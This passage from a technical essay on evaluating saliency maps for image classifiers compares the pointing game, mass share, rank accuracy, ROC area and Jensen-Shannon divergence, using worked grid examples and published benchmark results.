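where the last term in the numerator comes from the rounded corners of the margin. With r = 15, the small object gives (900 + 1,800 + 707)/50,176 = 6.8 per cent, nearly four times the original figure. (A margin with square corners gives 7.2 per cent.) An object of 112 by 112 pixels goes from 25 to 40 per cent. The margin thus helps most, in relative terms, with small objects, which are the ones that make the game hard.

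Having several objects of the same class in an image also raises a random point's chance of a hit. Five separate 30 by 30 sheep whose margins don't overlap give it a 34 per cent chance, and the image still counts as difficult if it also contains another class, because the sheep cover only 9 per cent of it. In Nishankar and colleagues' photographs, where the objects are large, a random point would land in the box about six times in ten.

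Always pointing at the centre is a stronger baseline than pointing at random when photographers put their subjects in the middle. The centre scores 42.6 per cent on the difficult VOC07 images, which exceeds even the 40 per cent chance that a random point hits a single square object at the size limit. COCO's busier scenes reduce the centre's score to 27.7 per cent, which leaves far more room to tell methods apart. Some later tests remove the centre's advantage altogether by arranging several images in a mosaic.

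### The example maps, and ties

On the 10 by 10 grid, the four maps score as follows, with and without a tolerance of one pixel that includes diagonal neighbours.

| Map | Peak | No tolerance | One-pixel tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALF-OVERLAPPING | row 2, column 4 | hit | hit |
| ADJACENT | row 2, column 5 | miss | hit |
| DISTANT | any of its pixels | miss | miss |
| SINGLE-PIXEL | row 2, column 2 | hit | hit |

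SINGLE-PIXEL has an IoU of 0.0625 but does as well here as HALF-OVERLAPPING. With the tolerance, ADJACENT also gets the full score, although none of its attribution is on the object. The tolerance enlarges the target from 16 pixels to 25, which raises a random point's chance of a hit from 16 to 25 per cent.

Without the tolerance, the pointing game, like IoU, gives ADJACENT and DISTANT the same score. The tolerance separates them only because the peak of ADJACENT happens to fall within the margin. A peak two columns from the square would score the same as one in the far corner of the grid.

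These results depend on the peaks assigned to the maps. Three of the maps are even, so each map's 16 highlighted pixels tie for the maximum. For HALF-OVERLAPPING, a program that scans from the top left and keeps the first maximum would choose row 1, column 3, which is a hit. A program that keeps the last maximum would choose row 4, column 6, which is a miss. If the program breaks ties at random, an even map's expected score is its pixel precision, the fraction of its highlighted pixels that lie on the object. For HALF-OVERLAPPING, this is 0.5.

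Ties are a practical problem for methods that produce binary masks. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, look for the region of a given size that best preserves the class score when everything outside it is blurred. The resulting mask marks each pixel as in or out, so it has no single highest point. For the pointing game, they computed masks covering 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of each VOC07 image, and smaller areas for COCO. They added the four masks together, so that pixels selected at every size got the highest total, then blurred the sum with a standard deviation of 9 per cent of the image's shorter side, or about 20 pixels when that side is 224 pixels.

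This procedure produces a usable peak and favours regions that stay important at every size. But the peak depends on the four areas and the width of the blur as well as on the masks, so the method uses more processing than Zhang and colleagues intended for the pointing game.

### How much depends on one pixel

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed how fragile a score based on one pixel can be. They trained a sparse linear classifier on images of handwritten digits and drew boxes around the digits. Each pixel contributes its weight times its value to a linear model's score, so the exact attribution map is known. The model scored 100 per cent in the pointing game. Wang and Wang then changed the weight of the top-left pixel so that this pixel contributed the most to every class score. The change raised all the class scores by the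 same amount, so accuracy stayed at 79.51 per cent, but the pointing score fell to 0.

They conclude that the metric can penalise a faithful map for a peculiarity of the model. This is true for the raw class score, to which the corner contributes most, but the corner has no influence on which class wins. If they had explained the softmax probability with a gradient map, the corner would have received zero, because a weight that is equal for every class cancels out of the formula for ∇p_c. Part of the collapse therefore comes from the choice of output. The rest comes from the game's use of a single pixel, since a region made of the top tenth of pixels would have gained the corner and lost only one other pixel.

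Smoothing can also move the peak off the object. In *Ablation Path Saliency*, Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) optimise a sequence of masks that gradually replaces an image with a blurred copy, and smooth the masks to keep them from exploiting quirks of the classifier. Strong smoothing tended to push the peak to the edge of the image. They suggest this happens because a bump in the corner has three-quarters of its slope outside the image, where it adds nothing to the roughness that smoothing reduces. In one photograph, the highlighted region still covered enough of a dog's head to preserve the classification, but its peak lay in front of the nose.

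On 100 VOC07 images, a heavily smoothed variant scored 52.4 per cent, compared with 71.4 per cent for pointing at the image centre. Suppressing values near the border corrected a real defect and raised the variant's score to 76.4 per cent. But it also moves peaks towards the centre, where a point scores well without any map, so some of the 24-point gain may have little to do with better attribution.

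### Networks, layers and software

Fong and colleagues also reran the game with newer methods and a newer network, ResNet50. Their VOC07 results are:

| Method | VGG16, all | VGG16, difficult | ResNet50, all | ResNet50, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 42.4 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| Gradient map | 76.3 | 56.9 | 72.3 | 56.8 |
| Deconvolution | 67.5 | 44.2 | 68.6 | 44.7 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 66.5 | 90.7 | 82.1 |
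| RISE | 86.9 | 75.1 | 86.4 | 78.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 74.0 | 90.4 | 82.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 76.1 | 88.9 | 78.7 |

RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages them, giving more weight to masks that leave the class score high. Contrastive excitation backprop scores seven points lower than RISE on VGG16 but four points higher on ResNet50, where it has the highest score on the full set. The ranking of methods on one network is therefore weak evidence of their ranking on another.

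The contrastive method's VGG16 score is within 0.1 points of the 2016 figure, and the gradient map's is within 0.3. But deconvolution drops from 75.5 per cent to 67.5, which is below the centre baseline. The difference may be because the 2016 study used an improved version of deconvolution and blurred the maps first.

The choice of layer affects the score as much as the choice of network. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) computed maps at many depths of ResNet50. Grad-CAM did well only at the last convolutional layer and scored below the centre baseline at most of the others. Its averaged gradients give every position the same weights, and the earlier layers respond to much the same features whatever the class, so its maps there cannot distinguish a cat from a dog. The gradient map improved away from the input, scoring 83.9 per cent at its best layer, compared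 with the 72.3 per cent Fong and colleagues had found at the input image. Rebuffi and colleagues chose the best layer by its pointing score, so 83.9 is a best case, but the gain is larger than most of the gaps between methods in the table.

Both studies used TorchRay, the software library that Fong and colleagues released with their paper. Sagemüller and Verdier found that it scores any class missing from the sample as 0 per cent and still includes that class in the average. If 10 of COCO's 80 classes are missing and a method scores 57 per cent in each of the other 70, the reported score is about 50 per cent. Grad-CAM scored 48.9 per cent on their first 100 COCO images, 57.1 per cent on the first 1,000 and 57.3 per cent on the full set. Scores calculated this way on small samples are not comparable with published results.

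### Letting a map reject an absent class

The standard game tests only classes that are in the picture, so it never penalises a map that strongly highlights something for an absent class. The researchers who introduced Grad-CAM added such cases to the protocol. They computed maps for the classifier's five highest-scoring classes and set a threshold on each map's peak value. A peak below the threshold is treated as a rejection of the class, which counts as a hit if the class is absent. With the GoogLeNet that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on COCO, Grad-CAM scored 70.58 per cent and contrastive excitation backprop 60.30 per cent.

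The Grad-CAM paper presented this variant as adding recall to a test of precision. The variant tests whether the height of the peak shows that the class is present. It does not measure pixel recall, since a single high pixel on the object still earns a hit. The test suits Grad-CAM, whose values tend to rise and fall with the class score. Excitation backprop, by contrast, distributes probability, so its peak may be high even for a class with a weak score, and the contrastive map nearly always has some positive values. The variant also brings back a threshold, and it cannot work on maps that have been divided by their maximum, because every peak is then 1.

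A method can also score well just by rejecting predictions. Zhang and colleagues needed about 116,000 maps for 40,137 COCO images, or 2.9 classes per image. On average, at least 2.1 of any five predicted classes must therefore be absent, so a method that rejected everything would score at least 42 per cent if each map counted equally. The ten-point difference is still evidence for Grad-CAM, but scores of 60.30 and 70.58 are less impressive given that baseline.

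### Object detectors and video

Researchers now use the pointing game on object detectors, which output boxes as well as classes, and not only on image classifiers. *ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) compared three attribution methods on COCO with the detector YOLOX. G-CAME hit the annotated box 94.31 per cent of the time, D-CLOSE 87.86 and D-RISE 86.55. The order changed on a faithfulness test that restores pixels in order of importance, deletes them in the same order, and subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. D-CLOSE scored highest at 0.881, followed by D-RISE at 0.769 and G-CAME at 0.644.

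G-CAME's design may explain much of its lead in the pointing game. It locates the detected object and multiplies its map by a Gaussian, which suppresses attribution farther from the object. Because the detector already predicts where the object is, the natural baseline is the centre of the predicted box, but the comparison doesn't include it. Without that baseline, the 94 per cent score may mostly measure how often the detector was right.

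*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) applies the pointing game to video, frame by frame, using 300 clips of people handling objects. A frame counts as a hit if the attribution peaks inside any box around a hand or an object. A random point scored 0.44 and the centre of the frame 0.70. With the middle-sized of three networks, Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored 0.66 and integrated gradients 0.70, so neither beat the centre. The paper's own method, also called READ, scored 0.81.

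They also tested a version in time, in which the frame with the most attribution must fall within an annotated step of a procedure, such as opening a bottle. About half the frames in these 300 clips belong to the step, so chance is about 0.5. Always choosing the centre frame scores only 0.073. READ scored 0.593, 0.533 and 0.583 on the three networks. The standard error at chance is about 0.03, so the first and third results are clearly above chance and the second is not. Layer-CAM scored as low as 0.177, largely because, with the two larger networks, its peak usually fell on the first frame whatever the clip showed.

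MambaLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for this type of network, scored best in the frame-by-frame game. Its peak was inside a box in 90 per cent of frames, nine percentage points more than READ's. However, READ placed a larger share of its total positive attribution inside the boxes (0.86 against 0.81), and this reversal occurred on all three networks.

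## The share of attribution inside the object

Mass share is the fraction of a map's positive attribution that lies in the annotated region. With negative values set to zero, m_i for the value of pixel i and A for the annotated region,

mass share = Σ_{i∈A} m_i / Σ_i m_i.

Mass share weights each pixel by its attribution, so it needs no cut-off and does not depend on a single peak. It is also the probability that a pixel lies on the object when pixels are drawn at random in proportion to their attribution. If all highlighted pixels have the same value, mass share equals pixel precision.

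Siméoni, Iscen and colleagues (2017) called this share "precision" in *Unsupervised object discovery for instance recognition*. Their maps mark patterns that recur across a photo collection, to help a search system find other pictures of the same object, rather than explain a classifier's output. The collection had about 27,000 images with boxes, so they divided the saliency inside the boxes by the total for the image and compared two kinds of map by their histograms.

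Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, arrived at the same quantity by adapting the pointing game, and called it the energy-based pointing game. Their attribution method, Score-CAM, masks the image with each activation grid and weights the grid by the resulting class score. They compared it with other methods on 500 ImageNet photographs, each with a single box covering at most half the picture, using VGG16. The mass share was 63.7 per cent for Score-CAM, 56.1 for Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask, 48.1 for Grad-CAM, 44.7 for integrated gradients, 41.3 for the gradient map and 36.3 for RISE.

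RISE's last place is surprising, because on VGG16 it narrowly beat Grad-CAM in the pointing game that Fong and colleagues ran. RISE probably came last because it gives each pixel the average class score over the random masks that leave it visible. A patch of sky with no influence on the classifier therefore gets the average score over all masks, which is above zero. Suppose that average is 0.3 and each of the 16 object pixels on the example grid gets 0.6. The mass share is then 9.6/(9.6 + 25.2) = 0.28, although the map separates object from sky perfectly. Subtracting 0.3 from every pixel raises the mass share to 1 without moving the peak.

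### Magnitudes and ranks

Several related measures differ from mass share in whether they use the size of the values or only their order.

Attribution localisation is mass share under another name, with an optional correction for object size. For an image of N pixels, the corrected score is

mass share × N / |A|.

A uniform map has a mass share of |A|/N, the fraction of the image that the object covers, so its corrected score is always 1. The highest possible corrected score is N/|A|, which is 2 for an object that fills half the image and 100 for one that fills a hundredth of it. Images with small objects can therefore dominate an average of corrected scores. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses attribution localisation on a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and exchanges information between them. The paper reports 0.711 for its own rule for passing relevance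 through the attention layers, and 0.624 when ordinary gradients replace that rule. These scores are presumably uncorrected, since a corrected score of 0.711 would be worse than a uniform map's.

Relevance rank accuracy, which Arras and colleagues introduced together with the name relevance mass accuracy for mass share, takes as many top pixels as the object has and counts how many lie on it:

rank accuracy = |top_K ∩ A| / |A|, with K = |A|.

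Top-k intersection uses the same count with a fixed k and divides by k:

top-k intersection = |top_k ∩ A| / k.

With k = 1, this is the pointing game.

The area under the ROC curve, or ROC area, treats the map as a classifier of pixels. It is the probability that a random pixel on the object has a higher value than a random pixel off it, with ties counting as half. If B is the set of pixels outside the region,

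ROC area = (1 / (|A||B|)) Σ_{i∈A} Σ_{j∈B} ( 1[m_i > m_j] + ½·1[m_i = m_j] ).

The example maps score as follows, with random tie-breaking for rank accuracy and a uniform map added.

| Map | Mass share | Corrected for area | Rank accuracy | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALF-OVERLAPPING | 0.5 | 3.13 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| ADJACENT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| DISTANT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| SINGLE-PIXEL | 1 | 6.25 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
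| UNIFORM | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

SINGLE-PIXEL gets a perfect mass share with one correct pixel out of 16, because mass share penalises attribution on the background but not incomplete coverage of the object. Rank accuracy and ROC area do depend on coverage. They reach 1 only if every object pixel ranks above every background pixel, and both score HALF-OVERLAPPING above SINGLE-PIXEL. Not requiring coverage is an advantage when explaining a classifier, which may use only part of an object. Arras and colleagues wanted both their measures to have this property, but only mass share fully does. None of the measures separates ADJACENT from DISTANT.

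Mass share also depends on how large the values are. Take a map with 2 on each of 16 object pixels and 1 on each of 84 background pixels. Its rank accuracy and ROC area are both 1, but its mass share is 32/116 = 0.28. Squaring the values raises the mass share to 0.43, and taking the fifth power raises it to 0.86, while the other two scores stay the same. This helps explain why summing squares across colour channels suited mass share in the tests by Arras and colleagues.

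A single extreme value can have the opposite effect. If the 16 object pixels have the value 1 and one stray background pixel has the value 16, the mass share is 0.5. Rank accuracy falls only to 15/16 and ROC area to 0.99. The pointing game scores this map as a miss.

### CLEVR-XAI

A low score on photographs may mean that the attribution is wrong or that the classifier used the background. Arras and colleagues built the CLEVR-XAI benchmark to make the second explanation much less likely. Its 10,000 computer-rendered scenes show three to ten cubes, balls and cylinders at random positions on a plain grey surface. The network answers a question about each scene, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and the rendering software supplies an exact mask of every object.

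The target object depends on the question, even within the same scene, so a map that highlights whatever stands out or always favours the centre will often be wrong. There are 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that may involve several. The test network, a Relation Network, compares pairs of image locations given the question and answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly.

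The average target covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so a uniform map has a mass share of about 0.03. All the objects together cover 2,654 pixels, or 0.16 of the image. Arras and colleagues scored each map against both the target and the full set of objects. Mass share is additive, so subtracting the target score from the all-objects score gives the share on the wrong objects. The table covers correctly answered simple questions, and its last column is rank accuracy on the target.

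| Method | Target | Other objects | Background | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Gradient map | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
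| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. In the table, the two measures rank the methods in nearly the same order. Scores for individual images vary more under mass share, as expected from the stray-pixel example. For the gradient map, the standard deviation is 0.35 for mass share and 0.18 for rank accuracy.

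Integrated gradients puts only 3 per cent of its attribution on the background, probably in part because the surface is grey. The method multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and a baseline image. The best baseline was the mean colour of the training images, which is also grey, so the difference is close to zero over most of the background whatever the network does. With a black baseline, the mass share on the target fell from 0.71 to 0.27. The method would not have this advantage on photographs with varied backgrounds.

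Grad-CAM's poor result is partly due to its low resolution. The network's four convolutional layers reduce the 128-pixel image to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each about 18 pixels wide. The average small target has 189 pixels, the area of a square less than 14 pixels wide. Even if Grad-CAM highlighted a single cell centred on such a square, bilinear enlargement would leave only 37 per cent of the attribution inside it. Resolution doesn't fully explain the result, because on targets of more than 1,000 pixels Grad-CAM's mass share is still only 0.29, against 0.82 for the gradient map, although both have a rank accuracy of 0.55. Arras and colleagues also blame the averaging of gradients over all positions.

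Wang and colleagues left guided backpropagation out of their comparison because they thought it behaved like an edge detector. CLEVR-XAI provides some evidence against this. An edge detector would mark all the objects whatever the question, and the target makes up only about 16 per cent of the object pixels. Guided backpropagation puts 0.58 of its attribution on the target and 0.14 on all the other objects, so it clearly responds to the question here. Arras and colleagues point out that this contradicts earlier tests with scrambled network weights, in which guided backpropagation failed to react while Grad-CAM passed.

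Their benchmark still rests on the assumption that the network looks at the target. To check it, they took only the questions about colour, whose answers are visible nowhere but on the object itself. The mass share of layer-wise relevance propagation was 0.87 on these questions, against 0.85 on all simple questions, which suggests that the network relies on the target for the other questions too. (It could still use shadows to judge shape, and the masks leave shadows out.)

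The score also depends on how well the network performs. In one example, the network was asked the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown", apparently because it had looked at a brown cylinder. All the attribution methods scored 0, which reflects the network's error rather than a fault in the maps. When the network was almost certain of a correct answer, with a probability above 0.99999, the mass share of layer-wise relevance propagation rose to 0.90.

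For complex questions, it is less clear which objects are relevant. A question may single out one object to ask about another, and the network may process several more before answering. The benchmark therefore provides four masks, ranging from only the objects the question singles out to every object in the scene. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.82, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.96 on these masks, from narrowest to widest, with questions that involve counting excluded. These scores don't show which mask is right, because enlarging a mask can never lower mass share.

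### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues used both the pointing game and mass share in their August 2026 benchmark. They tested thirteen methods on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and seven transformers, though two of the methods work only on the transformer ViT-B/16. The pointing game used boxes, and random points scored 0.61. Mass share used exact masks, for which a uniform map scores 0.18, and covered only six methods. Each cell below gives the fraction of images whose peak lies in the box, then the mass share on the mask.

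| Network | Gradient map | Input × gradient | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.44 | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.51 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.49 / 0.44 |
| Swin-B | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.67 / 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 |
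| PVT-v2 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.66 / 0.35 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.43 | 0.88 / 0.42 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.56 / 0.29 | 0.70 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.43 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.88 / 0.46 | 0.92 / 0.44 | 0.90 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.86 / 0.43 | 0.74 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.44 / 0.28 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.66 / 0.38 | 0.64 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.45 | 0.92 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.27 | 0.56 / 0.30 |

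On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92 in the pointing game, which leaves little room to compare them. Mass share, the fraction of attribution that falls inside the object, never exceeds 0.60. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's peak is always in the box, but nearly half its attribution lies off the object.

The two measures disagree most about Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16. Its peak lands in the box in only 49 per cent of images, less often than a random point, but its mass share of 0.44 is the second highest of the six methods. On PVT-v2, Grad-CAM++ scores higher than Grad-CAM in the pointing game but 0.01 lower in mass share, a difference too small to mean much.

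Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's lead under the box test is largely an artefact, because VarGrad matches or beats it in mass share on five of the eight networks. But VarGrad already matches or beats Grad-CAM in the pointing game on four of those five, and on the fifth, MobileViT-v2, it only ties in mass share. Averaged across the eight networks, VarGrad does move from behind Grad-CAM in pointing score (0.84 against 0.88) to slightly ahead in mass share (0.50 against 0.49).

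The comparison also replaces the peak with the whole map and the box with a mask, so it cannot show how much of the fall from 1.00 to 0.51 on Swin-B comes from each change. Scoring the peaks against the masks as well would separate the two effects.

Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT-B2 by both measures, with a pointing score below chance and a mass share of 0.27. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which combines information from the whole image with less computation than standard attention. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this spreads out the features Grad-CAM relies on. In a check on 20 images, the strength of the final features varied about half as much across positions in EfficientViT-B2 as in Swin-B.

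The ranking of methods changed with the network, as in the earlier pointing-game studies. In the pointing game, the rank correlation between networks averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings, and was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. SmoothGrad had the best average rank, ahead of Grad-CAM. LIME was the only method to score at least 0.80 on every network, but it was not among the six methods scored by mass share.

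### Mass share as a training target

In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) used mass share to train classifiers as well as to test them. They added a penalty to the classification loss to teach the network to place its attribution inside annotated boxes. One version of this penalty, the Energy loss, is the negative of mass share. Another, the L1 loss, scales the map to a maximum of 1 and averages its absolute difference from a box mask that is 1 inside and 0 outside.

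Under the L1 loss, the example map SINGLE-PIXEL scores 15/100 = 0.15 because it leaves out 15 pixels of the square, and HALF-OVERLAPPING scores 0.16 because it leaves out eight and adds eight outside. These scores are almost equal, although SINGLE-PIXEL is already perfect under the Energy loss. The L1 loss pushes a network to fill the whole box, including any background in the corners.

On the VOC07 and COCO photographs, the Energy loss gave the best mass share for a given classification accuracy, and the L1 loss gave the best IoU with few exceptions. These results are partly circular because each loss closely resembles the score it improves most. With annotations for only 25 VOC07 images, 1 per cent of the training set, mass share rose by up to 23.0 percentage points and IoU by 1.4. Judged by IoU alone, the training would have seemed to have little effect.

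Other results support the Energy loss more firmly. Rao and colleagues used the test images that had masks as well as boxes to measure how much of the attribution inside each box was on the object itself. The Energy loss beat the L1 loss in every configuration, although neither used the masks in training. Enlarging the training boxes by up to 50 per cent made little difference to networks trained with the Energy loss but markedly worsened the scores of those trained with the L1 loss.

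They also trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background, then tested on birds in front of the wrong one. Accuracy on water birds over land was 43.4 per cent without guidance. With boxes for 1 per cent of the training images, it was 51.1 per cent with the L1 loss and 56.1 with the Energy loss. Unlike mass share and IoU, accuracy does not favour either loss by design. The results varied by several points over four runs, so the benefit of guidance is much clearer than the difference between the losses.

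### ROC area for many small lesions

The mass share does not measure how much of the target a map covers, which is a drawback when an image contains many findings. If a retina has 30 lesions of equal size and a map highlights one of them perfectly and nothing else, its mass share is 1. Its ROC area is only 0.52, because the pixels of the other 29 lesions have the same attribution as the background.

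*Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* (Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh, 2026) uses ROC area to evaluate a network that produces a separate map for each of four signs of diabetic eye disease, including microaneurysms, which are often only a few pixels wide. The maps scored 0.948 to 0.996 on AUC-Judd, a form of ROC area from research on where people look in pictures. The evaluation compared lesion pixels only with the rest of the retina, so ranking lesions above the black border of the photograph did not raise the score.

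Training had pushed the maps towards lesion masks, so high scores are less surprising than for a method that explains an already trained classifier. When Alghamdi and colleagues removed that part of the training, the maps agreed less with the annotations because attention moved to regions outside the lesions, although these regions still raised the network's prediction.

A ROC area can also be close to 1 when much of the attribution is misplaced. At a ROC area of 0.948, an average lesion pixel ranks below 5.2 per cent of the healthy retina. If the lesions cover 0.1 per cent of the retina, the healthy tissue ranked above that pixel covers about 52 times the area of the lesions. Precision shows this problem much more clearly. For networks that outline microaneurysms, Alghamdi and colleagues put the best published area under the precision-recall curve on one of their test sets at about 0.28.

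## Jensen-Shannon divergence and regions that do not intersect

IoU, pixel precision, pixel recall and mass share are all 0 for any two regions that share no pixels, however far apart they are. ROC area also gives ADJACENT and DISTANT the same score.

Suppose a radiologist has drawn a box around a nodule in the left lung, and two attribution methods miss it. One highlights the tissue just below the box, perhaps because its grid is coarse. The other highlights a lead marker in the corner of the film. Anyone would prefer the first map, but each map scores zero and lowers its method's average equally.

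Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2024), in *Evaluating the quality of visual explanations on chest X-ray images*, proposed Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) as the remedy. They compared six metrics and judged that only JSD distinguished near misses from distant ones. But JSD, like IoU, has the same value for every pair of regions that do not intersect. The values in the paper that seem to show otherwise are mathematically impossible.

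### Two divergences

Divergences compare probability distributions, so the map and the annotation must each sum to 1. Let m_i be the map's value at pixel i, with negative values already removed, and let a_i be 1 inside the annotated region and 0 outside. Then

p_i = m_i / Σ_j m_j and q_i = a_i / Σ_j a_j.

After normalisation, every annotated pixel has the value 1/|A|. An empty map or an image without a box can't be normalised, so it needs a separate rule.

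The older of the two measures is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i).

The KL divergence between p and q is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as p puts weight where q has little. It isn't symmetric, and it has no upper limit. *Investigation of confinement-deconfinement transition via probability distributions* (2017), a physics paper, prefers Jensen-Shannon divergence partly for this second reason. The lack of a limit is a serious defect for attribution maps, because q_i is zero outside the box and a single pixel of attribution there makes the divergence infinite.

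Software usually avoids the division by zero by adding a small constant ε to the top and bottom of the fraction, so the result depends on ε. For an even highlight of 1,000 pixels that misses the box entirely, KL divergence (using natural logarithms) is about 6.9 with ε = 10⁻⁶ and about 16.1 with ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

JSD avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, r_i = (p_i + q_i)/2:

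JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p, r) + ½ KL(q, r).

Wherever p or q is positive, r is positive too, so nothing becomes infinite. Pixels where both are zero contribute nothing.

The ratio p_i / r_i can never exceed 2, because r_i is at least half of p_i. Each logarithm is therefore at most log 2, and so is their weighted average, as *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) shows. The maximum is 1 bit with base-2 logarithms and ln 2, or 0.693, nats with natural logarithms. Some authors report the square root of JSD, which *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) calls the Jensen-Shannon distance, and others report 1 − JSD as a similarity. The same map can therefore have different scores, so a paper has to specify both the logarithm base and the form it reports.

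*Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016) relates JSD to mutual information, the amount that one random quantity reveals about another. If a fair coin toss decides whether we draw a random pixel in proportion to the map or to the annotation, JSD is the number of bits that the pixel reveals about the toss. This is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no pixel, because the pixel then reveals the result of the toss completely. Once they share no pixel, moving the highlight farther from the annotation can't increase JSD.

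*Nonparametric likelihood-free inference with Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2022) cites Sibson's 1969 theorem that JSD reaches its maximum if and only if the two distributions have no common support, meaning there is no point where both are positive.

### The chest X-ray study

Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar wanted a number that could replace visual inspection of explanations for a chest X-ray classifier. They trained six convolutional networks on CheXpert's image labels and kept InceptionV3, whose area under the ROC curve for classification ranged from 77 per cent for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) to 95 per cent for pneumothorax (air around the lung). They explained its predictions on VinDr-CXR images with LIME, which scores patches of the image called superpixels. To make the results more stable, they raised the number of altered copies of each image from LIME's usual 1,000 to 3,000. They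 took the one, two or four highest-scoring superpixels as the explanation.

The explanation and the radiologists' boxes were both turned into binary masks before scoring, so a superpixel that LIME weighted heavily counts the same as one whose weight was just high enough to be selected.

They set five criteria for a good metric:

- Informativeness: the value is never zero, whatever the arrangement of the two regions.
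- Localisation: an explanation close to the annotation scores better than a distant one, even without overlap.
- Coverage: explanations that match the annotated region score best, and departures from it cost something.
- Multi-target capturing: every annotated region in the image counts.
- Proportionality: a larger disagreement gives a correspondingly larger value.

Their verdicts were as follows.

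| Metric | Informativeness | Localisation | Coverage | Multi-target | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSD | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| IoU | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Mean absolute error | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Pixel precision | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Pixel recall | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Pixel accuracy | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Mean absolute error is the fraction of pixels on which the two masks disagree. Pixel accuracy, the fraction on which they agree, is always 1 minus the mean absolute error, so one of the six metrics is redundant.

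The objections to the other metrics are mostly sound. Mean absolute error and accuracy measure how many pixels are wrong but ignore where they are, and they change little when the regions are small, because most of the image is background that both masks leave out. Precision ignores false negatives, and recall ignores false positives.

The evidence that JSD does better comes from twelve example explanations. Nine overlap the boxes to different degrees, and three miss them completely. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar order these three from most to least desirable, and the printed JSD values rise in the same order (0.693, 0.734, 0.806), while IoU, precision and recall are 0 for all three. The second of the three marks a larger wrong area than the third, but part of it lies nearer to a box, so JSD appears to reflect distance.

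### JSD for two masks

Because both inputs are binary masks, JSD can be worked out exactly. P and R again stand for pixel precision and pixel recall. The pixels that matter fall into three groups:

- Highlighted pixels outside the annotation hold a share 1 − P of the map. There q_i = 0, so p_i / r_i = 2 and the logarithm is 1 bit. They contribute (1 − P)/2.
- Annotated pixels outside the highlight hold a share 1 − R of the annotation and contribute (1 − R)/2 in the same way.
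- Shared pixels hold a share P of the map and R of the annotation. They contribute ((P + R)/2) · (1 − h(P/(P + R))).

Here h is binary entropy, h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), which is 1 when x is one half and 0 when x is 0 or 1. Adding the three parts gives

JSD = 1 − ((P + R)/2) · h(P/(P + R)) bits.

For two masks, JSD depends only on precision and recall, as IoU does. If the masks don't intersect, precision and recall are both 0 and JSD is 1, however far apart the masks are, because no term in the formula depends on where the pixels are.

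The table gives the scores of the example maps and of a uniform map that covers the whole grid.

| Map | P | R | IoU | JSD, bits | JSD, nats | Square root of JSD in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALF-OVERLAPPING | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.707 |
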